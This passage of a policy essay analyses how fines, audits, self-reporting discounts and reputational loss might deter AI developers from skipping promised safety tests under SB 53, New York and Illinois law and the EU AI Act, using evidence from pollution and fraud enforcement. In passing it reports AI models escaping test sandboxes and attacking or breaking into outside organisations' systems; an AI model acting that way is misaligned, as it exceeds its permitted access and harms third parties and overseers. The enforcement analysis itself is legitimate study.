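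By 24 November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves.

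Even if the Office gets complete answers, they might not establish a breach. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover such tests. If they are right, the Office has almost no chance of proving a breach over an accident with an unreleased model.

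The exemption should matter less when a developer skips the tests on a model that it then sells. Once the model is on the EU market, the developer must evaluate it properly and cannot easily defend the omission by saying that it happened before the model went on sale. The developer would also have a weaker claim to the exemption if the model involved in an accident was already on sale, although it could still say that it was using that copy for research.

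After requesting information, the Office can evaluate a model itself and then require the provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission can also close a case by making a provider's promises legally binding, without formally finding an infringement. A developer that skipped tests might then have to test properly in future but pay no fine. Christoph also considers the Office badly understaffed, and cites a report recommending at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI.

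### Whether anyone has paid a fine

No fine under any of the four laws had become public by early December 2026. New York and Illinois could not have imposed one, because the duties in both states begin in 2027 or later. In California, the only public lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relied on other laws, and neither of the Midas Project's accusations had led to a public SB 53 case. The Commission was still gathering information in late November.

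Four months without an EU fine is weak evidence that the Commission will be lenient. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph points out that none of these early cases produced a fine in the first year. California's record is a little longer but just as hard to interpret, because the Attorney General can investigate in secret.

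More information should come in 2027, when California must begin publishing annual reports. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the Office of Emergency Services will release anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it learns of. The Attorney General will also publish a report. Until then, developers have to guess how likely they are to pay a penalty, and one that wants to release a model quickly may underestimate the likelihood.

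### Why a company might avoid finding its own breaches

Much of the evidence against a company comes from inside it, for instance from records of what its models did or from reviews of its staff's work. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that large penalties can therefore discourage a company from monitoring itself. Monitoring deters employees from breaking the law, but it also produces evidence about the breaches that still happen. If n is the number of breaches, p the chance that the state punishes each one, and F the penalty, the company expects to pay

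n × p × F

When a developer monitors its staff closely, they commit fewer breaches, but each breach is more likely to be punished because monitoring creates records. Suppose that staff cut promised checks short ten times a year and the state punishes 2% of these breaches. If close monitoring reduced the breaches to four but raised the chance of punishment to 10%, the expected number of penalties would double from 0.2 to 0.4 a year. This would add $200,000 a year to the company's expected penalties if the fine were $1 million, and $20 million if it were $100 million. The larger fine gives this company a strong reason not to monitor, even though monitoring would prevent six breaches a year.

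If monitoring reduced the breaches to one, however, the expected number of penalties would fall to 0.1, and a larger fine would make monitoring more attractive. It therefore doesn't follow from Arlen's argument that large fines always backfire. Whether a large fine backfires depends on how many breaches monitoring prevents for each one it exposes.

Incident reporting is especially vulnerable to this problem. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers a critical safety incident. A company that monitors its models less will therefore usually have fewer incidents to report. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. That may have been carelessness rather than strategy, but the rule still gives companies a reason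 to monitor less. According to KQED, nobody in government can say how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

The usual remedy is to charge a company less if it reports its own breach. Assume that an incident happened because a developer had left out a promised safeguard, and that reporting the incident would reveal this. Let q be the chance that the state finds out anyway. If it does, the company pays F for the missing safeguard and F again for the missing report, so concealment costs 2qF on average. If it reports, it pays a share s of the normal penalty for the safeguard. Reporting is cheaper when

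s < 2q

The less likely the state is to detect a breach itself, the closer the discount for reporting one has to be to a full waiver of the penalty. If the state would find out one time in ten, the company needs a discount of more than 80% before reporting makes financial sense, compared with just over 20% if the state would find out four times in ten.

A discount for self-reporting need not encourage breaches. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that the state can fine offenders who report themselves roughly what they would pay on average if they kept quiet, given the chance of being caught. Leaving out the safeguard then costs a developer about as much on average as it would without the discount, and the state learns about the incident sooner.

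None of the AI laws promises such a discount. A judge or the Commission might still lower the penalty for a developer that was honest, but a developer with a 15-day deadline cannot count on it.

Evidence from price-fixing gives some reason for caution. US authorities offer amnesty to the first cartel member that confesses, and they strengthened this offer in the 1990s. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that the stronger policy had no significant effect on when cartels broke up. It could still have helped prosecutors find cartels or discouraged new ones from forming. Amnesty would probably put less pressure on an AI developer than on a cartel member, because a developer that hides an incident usually has no partner who might confess first.

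A legislature could also punish developers for failing to monitor for incidents. OpenAI already states in its framework that it detects incidents through automated monitoring, employee reports and user feedback, among other channels. If the company let its monitoring lapse, the state could argue that it had failed to follow its framework. A specific legal duty to keep activity records for every test would make such a failure much easier to prove.

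### What Illinois's audits could change

The yearly audits that Illinois requires from 2028 should help most with breaches that outsiders cannot see, because auditors will see unredacted records. If the audit raised the chance that someone notices a breach from 50% to 90%, and the chance of proving it from 60% to 80%, the total in the table would rise from about 11% to 26%. Officials in California and New York could also follow up the published findings.

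But even at 26%, deterring the $8 million breach would take a penalty of more than $31 million, about ten times Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation. The developer also pays the auditor, which may make the auditor reluctant to report bad news. In the cases from 1996 to 2004, auditors were not among the main groups that discovered fraud.

A weak framework also makes an audit easier to pass. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the new framework, because in her view the company designed it to be easy to meet.

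## Whether larger fines change what companies do

Audits would raise the chance that a developer pays a fine. A legislature can also raise the fine, and in theory doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of paying it. Economists have tested this mainly on polluting factories, because American environmental agencies record which plants broke the rules, which the authorities punished, and what happened afterwards. In these studies, higher penalties usually went with fewer violations, but the size of a fine seems to have mattered less than whether the authorities fined anyone at all.

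### A tenfold rise in hazardous-waste fines

In the 1980s, critics complained that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined companies less for mishandling hazardous waste than they saved by doing so. The agency issued a new penalty policy in October 1990 to remove that profit, according to *The Double Jeopardy Problem Inherent in RCRA Enforcement* (Arfmann, 1991). *Where Things Stand with Hazardous Waste Regulation* (Stafford, 2009) reports that fines rose in 1991 to 10 or 20 times their previous level and that compliance increased.

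An increase in fines for hazardous waste violations is the closest match to a proposal to raise SB 53's cap. Sarah Stafford, an economist at the College of William & Mary, tested its effect in *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations* (Stafford, 2002) by comparing violations before and after the increase. She had no data on the fines that companies actually paid, as Shimshack and Ward (2005) point out in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, so her result concerns the threat of higher fines. Comparing violations over time can also make fines appear responsible for improvements that had other causes, such as companies getting used to the rules. And regulators learn whether a site complies only if they inspect it, so Stafford (2003) had to correct statistically for uninspected sites in a study of 8,000 sites.

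Hazardous-waste law resembles the AI laws in some of what it requires. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford 2005) explains that companies must keep records, report the waste they produce and train their staff, as well as handle waste safely. But companies gain much less by breaking hazardous-waste law than by breaking the AI laws. When the EPA extended the rules to some chemical wastes in 2001, it estimated that complying would cost between $736 and $156,842 a year, depending on the type of waste and how the company treated it.

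With gains of that size, a tenfold increase in the fine can easily make a profitable breach unprofitable. Suppose a plant saves $50,000 by breaking the rules and has a one-in-four chance of being fined. A $30,000 fine costs it $7,500 on average, so it breaks the rules, but a $300,000 fine costs it $75,000, so it complies. If California restored the $10 million maximum from the earlier draft of SB 53, and the chance of a penalty were one in ten, the fine for one violation would deter breaches worth up to $1 million. A developer would still profit from skipping a full round of tests, even if that saved only $8 million, the low estimate.

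Stafford cautions that larger fines and more inspections may do little to prevent accidental violations. The hazardous-waste rules cover more than 600,000 sites, including dry cleaners and photo finishers, and many of their violations appear to come from confusion about the rules rather than a decision to break them. *Rational or Confused Polluters?* found signs of both calculation and ignorance. Violations were more common where complying cost more and less common where inspections were more likely, but those two factors did not fully explain the violations. Sites were less likely to violate the rules in states that helped companies understand them.

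Larger fines may work better on AI developers in this respect. A company with a large legal department knows that SB 53 exists, and it wrote the framework it has to follow. It can still break a promise by accident if the team preparing a release has not read the framework or reads an ambiguous sentence differently from the Attorney General. But a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars would give the company a good reason to make sure the team had read the framework.

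### How one fine affected other mills

Shimshack and Ward studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit that limited its discharge of two common water pollutants and had to report its discharges every month. In those nine years, regulators issued only 24 fines for exceeding the limits. The fines ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000.

In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% on average across all the mills in the state. In the second year it was about 27% lower than before the fine, though that result could have been due to chance. The fined mill improved barely more than the mills that weren't fined. Shimshack and Ward conclude that a fine works mainly through the regulator's reputation, because other mills see that it is willing to fine and expect that they could be next.

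The size of the fine mattered much less. A fine 1% larger reduced the statewide probability of a violation by only 0.11%. If that relationship held over a wide range, doubling a fine would cut violations by about 7%, a tenfold increase by 22% and a hundredfold increase by 40%. These figures may overstate the effect of size. The calculation treated a year without a fine as a fine of zero, so part of the 0.11% probably reflects the difference between no fine and some fine, and 24 fines are too few to separate that difference very well from the effect of size.

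Regulators also sent these mills 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine, and these had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an extra fine. Inspectors were already visiting each mill about once a year, so this result is weak evidence of what a first inspection would do in a place like California, where nobody routinely inspects AI developers.

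Shimshack and Ward's data make it less likely that fined mills improved only because a bad spell was ending anyway. On average, more than five months passed between a violation and the fine, while a mill's bad spells faded within about three. However, Kang and Silveira note that these data, like those in several similar studies, do not link each fine to a particular violation. The mills also reported their own discharges, so a fine could have frightened some of them into false reports. But mills reported much the same compliance whether or not an inspector was present, and false reporting could send an employee to prison.

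For the AI laws, these results suggest that the first SB 53 penalty could change the behaviour of every large developer. If it raised their estimate of the chance of punishment from 2% to 20%, the expected penalty for one violation would rise from $20,000 to $200,000. That might be enough to get reports filed on time, but it would still be far below the $8 million gain from skipping a round of tests. Under the $1.5 billion maximum that the EU might apply to Anthropic in 2027, the same change would raise the expected penalty from $30 million to $300 million. Because the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment, a reputation for punishing breaches achieves little when the fine is tiny compared with the gain.

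### When breaking the rules still paid

The mills could avoid most violations cheaply, by maintaining their equipment and being careful. The results are different in pollution cases where compliance requires a large investment. In *Profiting from Pollution*, Atkinson examined every civil enforcement action under the Clean Air Act against factories, power plants and other fixed sources, and used the EPA's own method to calculate what each company had gained from its violations. Taken together, the violations were profitable even after the penalties, and the largest ones were almost always profitable.

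In a 2015 settlement, for example, the mining company ASARCO agreed to spend an estimated $150 million to bring its Arizona copper smelter into line with rules it had been breaking since 2005, and to pay a $4.5 million penalty. If the company could earn 5% a year on the money it had not yet spent, the delay was worth $7.5 million a year. The penalty took back about seven months of that gain from a ten-year breach.

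Every company in Atkinson's data had been caught. A company considering a similar breach would also count the chance of never being caught, which makes the breach even more attractive. This is consistent with the results from the paper mills, because a modest fine can deter a company from neglecting a filter without deterring it from postponing a $150 million investment.

Adding the price of compliance to the fine can overstate what enforcement costs a company. In the 2011 financial year, EPA enforcement led companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control and pay $168 million in fines, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*. But the law already required much of that investment, so the companies mainly lost the benefit of delaying it further. The fines, which were closer to a true punishment, made up less than 1% of the total.

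Competition law provides some evidence that companies respond to larger sums. In a 1981 study of American bread prices, Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Joseph Sidak found that bakers lowered their mark-ups when the Department of Justice prosecuted price-fixing. They attributed this to the threat of large damages in lawsuits by customers, since the government's own penalties were small at the time. SB 53 does not let injured people sue under it, so a developer would face the threat of such damages only through other laws.

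The effect of one very large fine on a technology company is also uncertain. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year, for breaking an earlier privacy order. In 2023 the agency alleged that Facebook had not fully complied with the new order that came with the settlement either, which the company disputed. The settlement also required outside assessments and gave the board new duties, so any change in Facebook's conduct might be due to those rather than the fine. We also can't know from this case how Facebook would have behaved after a fine of $50 million.

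### Whether a small fine can backfire

A small fine could be worse than none if it weakens a person's other reasons for obeying. The best-known example is an experiment at ten day-care centres in Israel, which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000. After four weeks of observation, six centres began charging parents 10 shekels, then worth less than $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, lateness at those centres rose to about twice its earlier level, and it stayed there after they dropped the fine. There was no such rise at the other four.

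Parents may have stopped feeling guilty because they were now paying for the teacher's time, in which case the fine had become a price. They may also have learned from the fine that the consequence of repeated lateness was 10 shekels. Before, they could only guess what would happen, and perhaps feared that the centre would expel their child.

Guilt towards a teacher has no close equivalent in a company, where lawyers and accountants review many decisions. The second explanation could apply more easily. Before SB 53, a developer that broke a published safety promise didn't know how governments would respond, and might have feared a harsh new law. It now knows that one violation of SB 53 carries a fine of at most $1 million. Unlike the late parents, it would also face a public lawsuit by the state.

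There is some evidence of the same effect in companies. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2023) studied water pollution from chemical plants. When punishment was already fairly likely and severe, making it more likely or more severe reduced pollution, and likelihood had the stronger effect. When both were low, increases in either were followed by more pollution.

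In the working version of the study, Earnhart and Friesen (2014) explain this by adding a manager's own wish to obey the law to Becker's model. In simplified form, the manager breaks the rule when

g > pF + Z

Z is the dollar value that the manager places on complying for its own sake. A fine raises the expected penalty, pF, but can lower Z. Suppose a breach would gain $150,000, and a manager who faces no fine values compliance at $200,000 and therefore complies. A small fine adds an expected penalty of $10,000 but makes the matter feel like an ordinary business decision, and Z falls to $100,000. The total is now $110,000, which is less than the gain from a breach, so the manager breaks the rule. A fine with an expected penalty of $300,000 would restore compliance even if Z fell to zero.

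The working version covered 508 large plants between 1995 and 2001. On average they discharged about a third of what their permits allowed, so plants that polluted more often stayed within the law but with a smaller safety margin. The loss of goodwill is only one possible explanation, because the data cover what plants discharged, not how their managers felt.

Earnhart and Friesen had also surveyed environmental managers at chemical plants, asking how they would respond to hypothetical fines of different sizes and likelihoods (*Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, 2012). The managers were equally sensitive to a fine's size and its likelihood. They were also more willing to comply after a hypothetical fine, even when the next fine was no larger or more likely. Plants whose staff and management cared about the environment were more likely to comply. None of the plants had received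 a real penalty in the previous two years, and people can behave worse than their answers to hypothetical questions suggest.

A law is most likely to backfire when it punishes companies for abandoning what they already did voluntarily. Many staff at the leading AI developers test models because they fear what an untested model might do. If the American caps led managers to treat skipped tests as a $1 million expense, the laws could weaken this motive, which is stronger than the fine. A high cap would reduce that risk, as would a court describing the breach as serious wrongdoing when it imposed the penalty.

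### Fines that rise with each violation

The EPA punishes repeat air polluters more heavily than first offenders, and designates some of them as high-priority violators. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how this escalation affects pollution, using a model in which each plant decides when to invest in cleaner equipment, knowing how the regulator will treat its next violation. In the model, if the EPA stopped escalating and plants paid the same total in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep the damage constant without escalation, fines would have to rise by 519%.

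An example shows why escalation saves so much. A plant has broken the rules because of a faulty filter and will break them again next year unless it buys a new one for $30,000. If the fine is $20,000 for every violation, the plant keeps polluting and pays $40,000 in fines, because a second fine is cheaper than a new filter. A fine of $31,000 for every violation would make it replace the filter, but it would already owe $31,000 for the first violation. If the regulator charges $1,000 for the first violation and $31,000 for the second, the plant replaces the filter and pays only $1,000 in fines.

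According to Figueiredo's *Are dynamic fines effective in reducing the damage caused by pollution?*, the study covered 107,705 plants, a far larger sample than in the study of paper mills. But the EPA did not actually stop escalating fines, so the figures of 164% and 519% are predictions that depend on how well the model describes the choices of plants and regulators. Blundell and colleagues also found that the high-priority designation was itself a burden on most plants, so the benefit did not come from fines alone.

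New York and Illinois escalate fines mildly, tripling the maximum after the first violation, while California doesn't escalate them at all. If a breach gains a developer $8 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being punished, the fine for repeating it would have to exceed $80 million to deter the developer. A legislature could set that fine for repeat violations and keep the first fine at $1 million, which would spare a company that made one honest mistake from the larger fine. However, the low first fine would do little to prevent the first breach. A factory's first violation usually does limited damage, but the first model a developer releases without testing for weapons-related abilities could be dangerous.

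### Fines alone and fines with other measures

Reviews of many studies are less encouraging about fines. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, combined 80 results from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime, including pollution, financial offences and unfair trading. Neither laws nor punitive sanctions, used alone, had a significant deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory policies, such as inspections, had one, but not consistently. Only combinations of several measures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

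A related review from 2014 found even less effect. Ten studies of punitive sanctions showed no significant effect on companies, and neither did 18 studies of regulatory policies. Based on that review, CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Department of Justice rating, labels these strategies "Ineffective".

Those cross-sectional studies compared different companies at one time, which can hide a real effect. Regulators punish the worst companies most, so punished companies may look bad even if punishment improved them. The same problem appeared in Shimshack and Ward's simplest analysis, where mills that had received a formal order or notice were significantly more likely to break the limits over the following year. The link disappeared when the researchers allowed for some mills being persistently worse than others.

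There are other reasons not to read the reviews as proof that fines fail. They average across offences as different as price-fixing, false advertising and faulty paperwork, and the result may not describe any of them well. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, by the criminologist Braithwaite (2016), praised the 2016 review as diligent but acknowledged the limits of the studies behind it. 3ie, an organisation that assesses the quality of research on public policy, rates its confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues as low. By contrast, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) concluded from the environmental studies alone that enforcement reduces both violations and emissions.

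The finding about combinations is still plausible, because companies break rules for different reasons and each measure addresses a different one. A fine discourages a company that weighs the likely fine against the gain, advice helps one that misunderstood the rules, and an inspection catches one that hoped to go unnoticed. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend combining consistent inspections with cooperation or education. Of the AI laws, the EU's comes closest to this, followed by Illinois's once its audits begin.

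More measures do not always bring more compliance, however. Stafford cites research on hazardous-waste sites in Michigan which found that sites that audited themselves complied no better than others. The EPA also reduces or waives fines for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, but the violations they disclosed were typically minor, such as a missing report. A similar discount for AI developers might lead them to report many late filings but few skipped tests.

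### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The most detailed evidence that fines deter violations comes from paper mills, but paper mills differ from AI developers in most of the ways that matter for deterrence.

| | Paper mills, 1988–1996 | Large developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main breach | Discharging more than the permit's numerical limit | Departing from the company's own framework, or failing to publish or report |
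| Usual evidence | Monthly measurements | Company documents, whistleblowers, outside critics |
| Routine inspections | About one a year | None |
| Number | 217 mills in the study | A handful of companies |
| Fines | $48,000 on average | Up to $1 million per violation, none public so far |

To avoid a fine, a mill manager had to bring the discharge below the regulator's limit. A developer can avoid one by running the test it promised, arguing that its framework did not require the test, or removing the promise. If California raised its fines and violations fell, that would not show that developers were testing more. Researchers would have to look at the tests themselves, as Gray and Shimshack's review looked at emissions as well as violations.

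Because there are so few large developers, news of one fine would reach all of them within hours, and its effect on the other companies could be even stronger than it was among the mills. But regulators would have few occasions to impose one. On average, each mill was fined about once every 81 years. At that rate, a group of five developers would receive one fine about every 16 years, and the effect of a fine on other mills was already fading in the second year. A state that wanted to keep its reputation for enforcement would have to punish a much larger share of breaches, including small ones.

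The companies in these studies were also mostly mature businesses that expected to deal with the same regulator for decades, so a fine gave them reason to worry about the next inspection and about escalating penalties. A developer has less reason to care how the state will treat it in 2035 if its revenue has multiplied within a year and it thinks the next two models will decide its future.

None of the pollution studies examined fines set as a share of turnover, so they offer little direct guidance on the EU's 3% cap. The cap's advantage is that it can exceed the gain from a large breach, which the penalties in Atkinson's cases rarely did. The EU's fine could also affect testing in the United States. A developer usually releases the same model in both markets, so if it runs the evaluations the EU requires, it has the results for its American customers too. That would be good for safety, but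 if developers test thoroughly in 2028, researchers will struggle to tell whether the European fines, the Illinois audits or the companies' own fears were responsible.

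## What reputational loss adds to a fine

A developer fined for breaking a testing law may also lose customers, investors and staff. Defenders of a $1 million cap rely on these losses, because a fine that small deters very little by itself. In studies of other kinds of misconduct, economists found that such losses can be many times the fine, but mainly when a company wronged the people it does business with.

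### Measuring lost trust

Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers study share prices. If investors expect news of misconduct to drive away business, they pay less for the company's shares. Researchers measure the fall, allow for how the whole market moved, and subtract the costs that have other explanations:

reputational loss = fall in value − fines − compensation − correction of false accounts

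Suppose a company worth $100 billion admits that it deceived its customers, and its shares fall 6% on a day when the market falls 1%. If the shares normally move in line with the market, the news accounts for the other 5%, or $5 billion. The company later pays a $300 million fine and $700 million in compensation. The remaining $4 billion is the reputational loss, four times the legal cost. If the company also misstated its accounts, part of the $5 billion fall may simply correct an inflated share price. If honest accounts would have made the company worth $1.5 billion less all along, the reputational loss is $2.5 billion.

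The method counts any loss that researchers fail to subtract as reputational, including the time managers spend on an investigation, the cost of new internal controls and any stricter regulation that investors expect. It also assumes that investors guessed the eventual fine correctly on average.

### Who the misconduct hurts

The largest reputational losses come from accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 actions that US authorities brought for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. The 384 companies with full data lost 38% of their value on average, and $152.5 billion in total. Fines accounted for about 3% of the total, investors' lawsuits for between 5% and 6%, and the correction of false accounts for about 25%. The other two-thirds, $101.5 billion, was reputational loss, about 7.5 times the fines and lawsuits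 combined.

Most of the damage came well before any punishment. Shares fell by an average of 25% on the day of the first bad news, usually the company's own admission of a problem, but by only 5% when the authorities resolved the case. Regulators fined just 47 of the 585 companies. However, these were serious cases. More than three-quarters involved fraud charges, and about half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their case ended.

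*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' shares also fell, but only by about as much as the legal penalties, which left almost nothing to attribute to reputation. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and had fines for 148 of them, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the result and repeated the study with newer data. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the reputational loss was again too small to distinguish from zero.

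The likely reason is that a paper mill's customers get the same paper whether or not the mill pollutes a river. But investors who learn that a company falsified its accounts have reason to doubt its other statements, and will charge more to lend it money.

Accounting fraud and pollution differ in many other ways, so a comparison within one legal system is more convincing. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied British cases from 2001 to early 2011, mostly against financial firms. British regulators then usually announced a case only once, after deciding the fine, and private lawsuits rarely followed, so the study could measure the whole share-price reaction over three days. It started with 83 cases against listed companies and dropped those in which the news had leaked or other news might have moved the shares, which left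 40.

In 26 of these, the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it had wronged outsiders, for instance by running weak checks against money laundering or by manipulating markets. Regulators fined this second group slightly more as a share of company value, but investors did not mark down its shares.

| Study | Main victims | Cases | Reputational loss |
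|---|---|---|---|
| US false accounts (Karpoff and colleagues) | Investors | 384 | About 7.5 times fines and lawsuits |
| US pollution (Karpoff and colleagues) | Outsiders | 478, with fines known for 148 | Almost none |
| UK financial regulation (Armour and colleagues) | Customers or investors | 26 | 2.31% of company value, about 7.5 times fines and compensation |
| UK financial regulation (Armour and colleagues) | Outsiders | 14 | None |

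Across all 40 British cases, the paper puts the reputational loss at nearly nine times the fines and about five times the fines and compensation combined.

Lost trust is a better explanation for the fall in share price than the end of a profitable practice. Armour and colleagues compared breaches that clearly raised profits, such as misleading advertisements, with breaches that did not, such as careless handling of customers' data. The share price losses did not differ significantly between the two groups.

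The size of the fine did not significantly affect the reputational loss either. A developer may therefore lose as much trust under a low cap on fines as under a high one.

This gives legislators a reason to fine some breaches more heavily than others. The three researchers concluded in an article for the economics website VoxEU that penalties should be much greater when the victims are outsiders. Wehrly's *CEJS Fellowship Summary* explains that the expected total penalty should equal the harm, so legal penalties have to make up whatever the reputational loss does not cover. American pollution penalties did not adjust in this way. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an early version of the pollution study, found that they were highly variable and not significantly related to company size.

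### What the studies predict for a skipped test

If a developer skips its biologists' test, it mostly endangers people who don't do business with it. A business that uses the model to write software gets the same software whether or not the test was done. It would suffer in a pandemic like everyone else, but one customer's decision to leave hardly changes that risk, and that customer bears all the expense and effort of switching. The studies therefore predict little reputational loss. If they are right, nearly all the deterrence has to come from the fine.

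The British evidence gives little support to the argument that customers might take carelessness in one kind of test as a sign of carelessness in others, such as tests of their own data's security. Customers could have reasoned the same way about banks with weak money-laundering checks, but there is little sign that they did.

The prediction changes if the developer lies to customers and investors by falsely claiming it ran a test, because it has then deceived people it does business with. Anthropic is worth roughly $1 trillion, so a 2.31% loss would be $23 billion. Even with a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the expected loss would be $2.3 billion, almost four times the high estimate of $600 million for what it could gain by skipping a round of tests.

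Reputation may therefore counteract one fault in SB 53. The law's single penalty cap gives a developer that has skipped a test a financial reason to hide the omission, but the prospect of losing billions for lying is a much stronger reason to admit it. However, a developer that openly removes the test from its framework deceives nobody, so reputational loss could make developers more honest about their testing without making them test more.

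Reputational loss also does not require a successful prosecution. Let R be the loss and c the chance that the breach becomes public and people believe it. The developer then breaks the law when

g > cR + pF

The chance that a breach becomes public, c, is probably larger than the chance of paying a fine, p, because a breach can become public without leading to a fine. If c is 30%, a reputational loss of about $2 billion, or 0.2% of Anthropic's value, would deter even the high-case breach.

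No existing study could detect an effect this small. With 14 British cases involving outsiders, the margin of error was about two percentage points either way. A company worth a trillion dollars could lose several billion dollars and a study could still find "no significant loss."

This is weaker support for a modest cap than it seems. The average company in the British sample was worth about £24 billion, and larger companies tended to lose a smaller share of their value, although that result did not hold in some of the checks. The gain from a breach could also exceed $600 million if a late release would lower the company's share price.

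### Anthropic's growth after its incidents

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Its revenue run rate was about $65 billion at the end of July, according to a press report that You and Bye cite, and about $81 billion at the end of October. This growth is only weak evidence that customers did not mind the disclosures.

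Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without the incidents. If its run rate would otherwise have reached $85 billion, the incidents cost it $4 billion a year in sales, yet an outsider would see only growth in the published figures. The run rate is also volatile, since one busy month can raise it a great deal.

The growth was uneven too. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calculates that the run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, so it had risen by about $6 billion in two months. It then rose by $10 billion in October alone. The incidents might explain the slower months, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks there were other causes: customers disliked several of Anthropic's new models, admired a rival one from OpenAI, and were concerned about data retention with another Anthropic model. If he is right, customers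 reacted to a practice that affected them directly, which fits the pattern in the share-price studies.

Customers who objected to the incidents had no obviously safer supplier, since OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face that summer. A scandal that affects only one developer could cost it much more. No authority had publicly found that Anthropic had broken a testing law, so its sales in those months are weak evidence of what such a finding would cost.

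### What large customers could demand

About 250 customers each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, and more than 1,900 spent at least $1 million, according to EconoTimes. Losing a few of those 250 would cost Anthropic more than any American fine. If a skipped round of tests has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, exposure would have to cost $80 million in profit to deter the low-case breach, which gains the company $8 million. Assuming Anthropic keeps 40% of this revenue as profit, that equals $200 million in lost sales, or twenty customers that each spend $10 million a year leaving for one year. On the same assumptions, deterring the high-case breach would take a loss of $15 billion in sales, nearly a fifth of the run rate.

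Anthropic's S-1 filing warns that its dispute with the federal government could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers may delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The threat to Anthropic's reputation came from insisting on limits to how customers use its models, so a developer cannot assume that caution will always improve its standing with buyers.

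Extra contract terms could make a skipped test matter more to customers. A bank might insist on the right to cancel if the developer departs from its own framework, so that a departure would break a promise to the bank as well as endanger outsiders. Insurers that cover a developer's liability could have a similar effect, because they pay when outsiders get hurt and so have a reason to ask about testing. This may not work for the worst disasters. According to Nolan, the filing also warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

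A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) shows that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. The length is weak evidence of how much reputation Anthropic expects to lose, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The section is also addressed to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it has little about the risks to everyone else, who would be the likely victims of a skipped test.

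### Staff who object

Employees do business with the company too, but none of the three studies measured their reactions separately. Employees may be the group most likely to punish a skipped test, because some of them know about it before anyone outside does and they can resign without waiting for a court.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. According to an Axios investigation with more than two dozen sources, summarised in Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest models. But worried employees do not necessarily resign, and some may stay because they think they can do more good inside.

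Anthropic's stock-market listing could help staff who can sell their shares afford to leave, while those still waiting to receive shares have a reason to stay. If the strongest objectors leave, the remaining staff may put up less resistance to the next skipped test.

### Share prices after the listing

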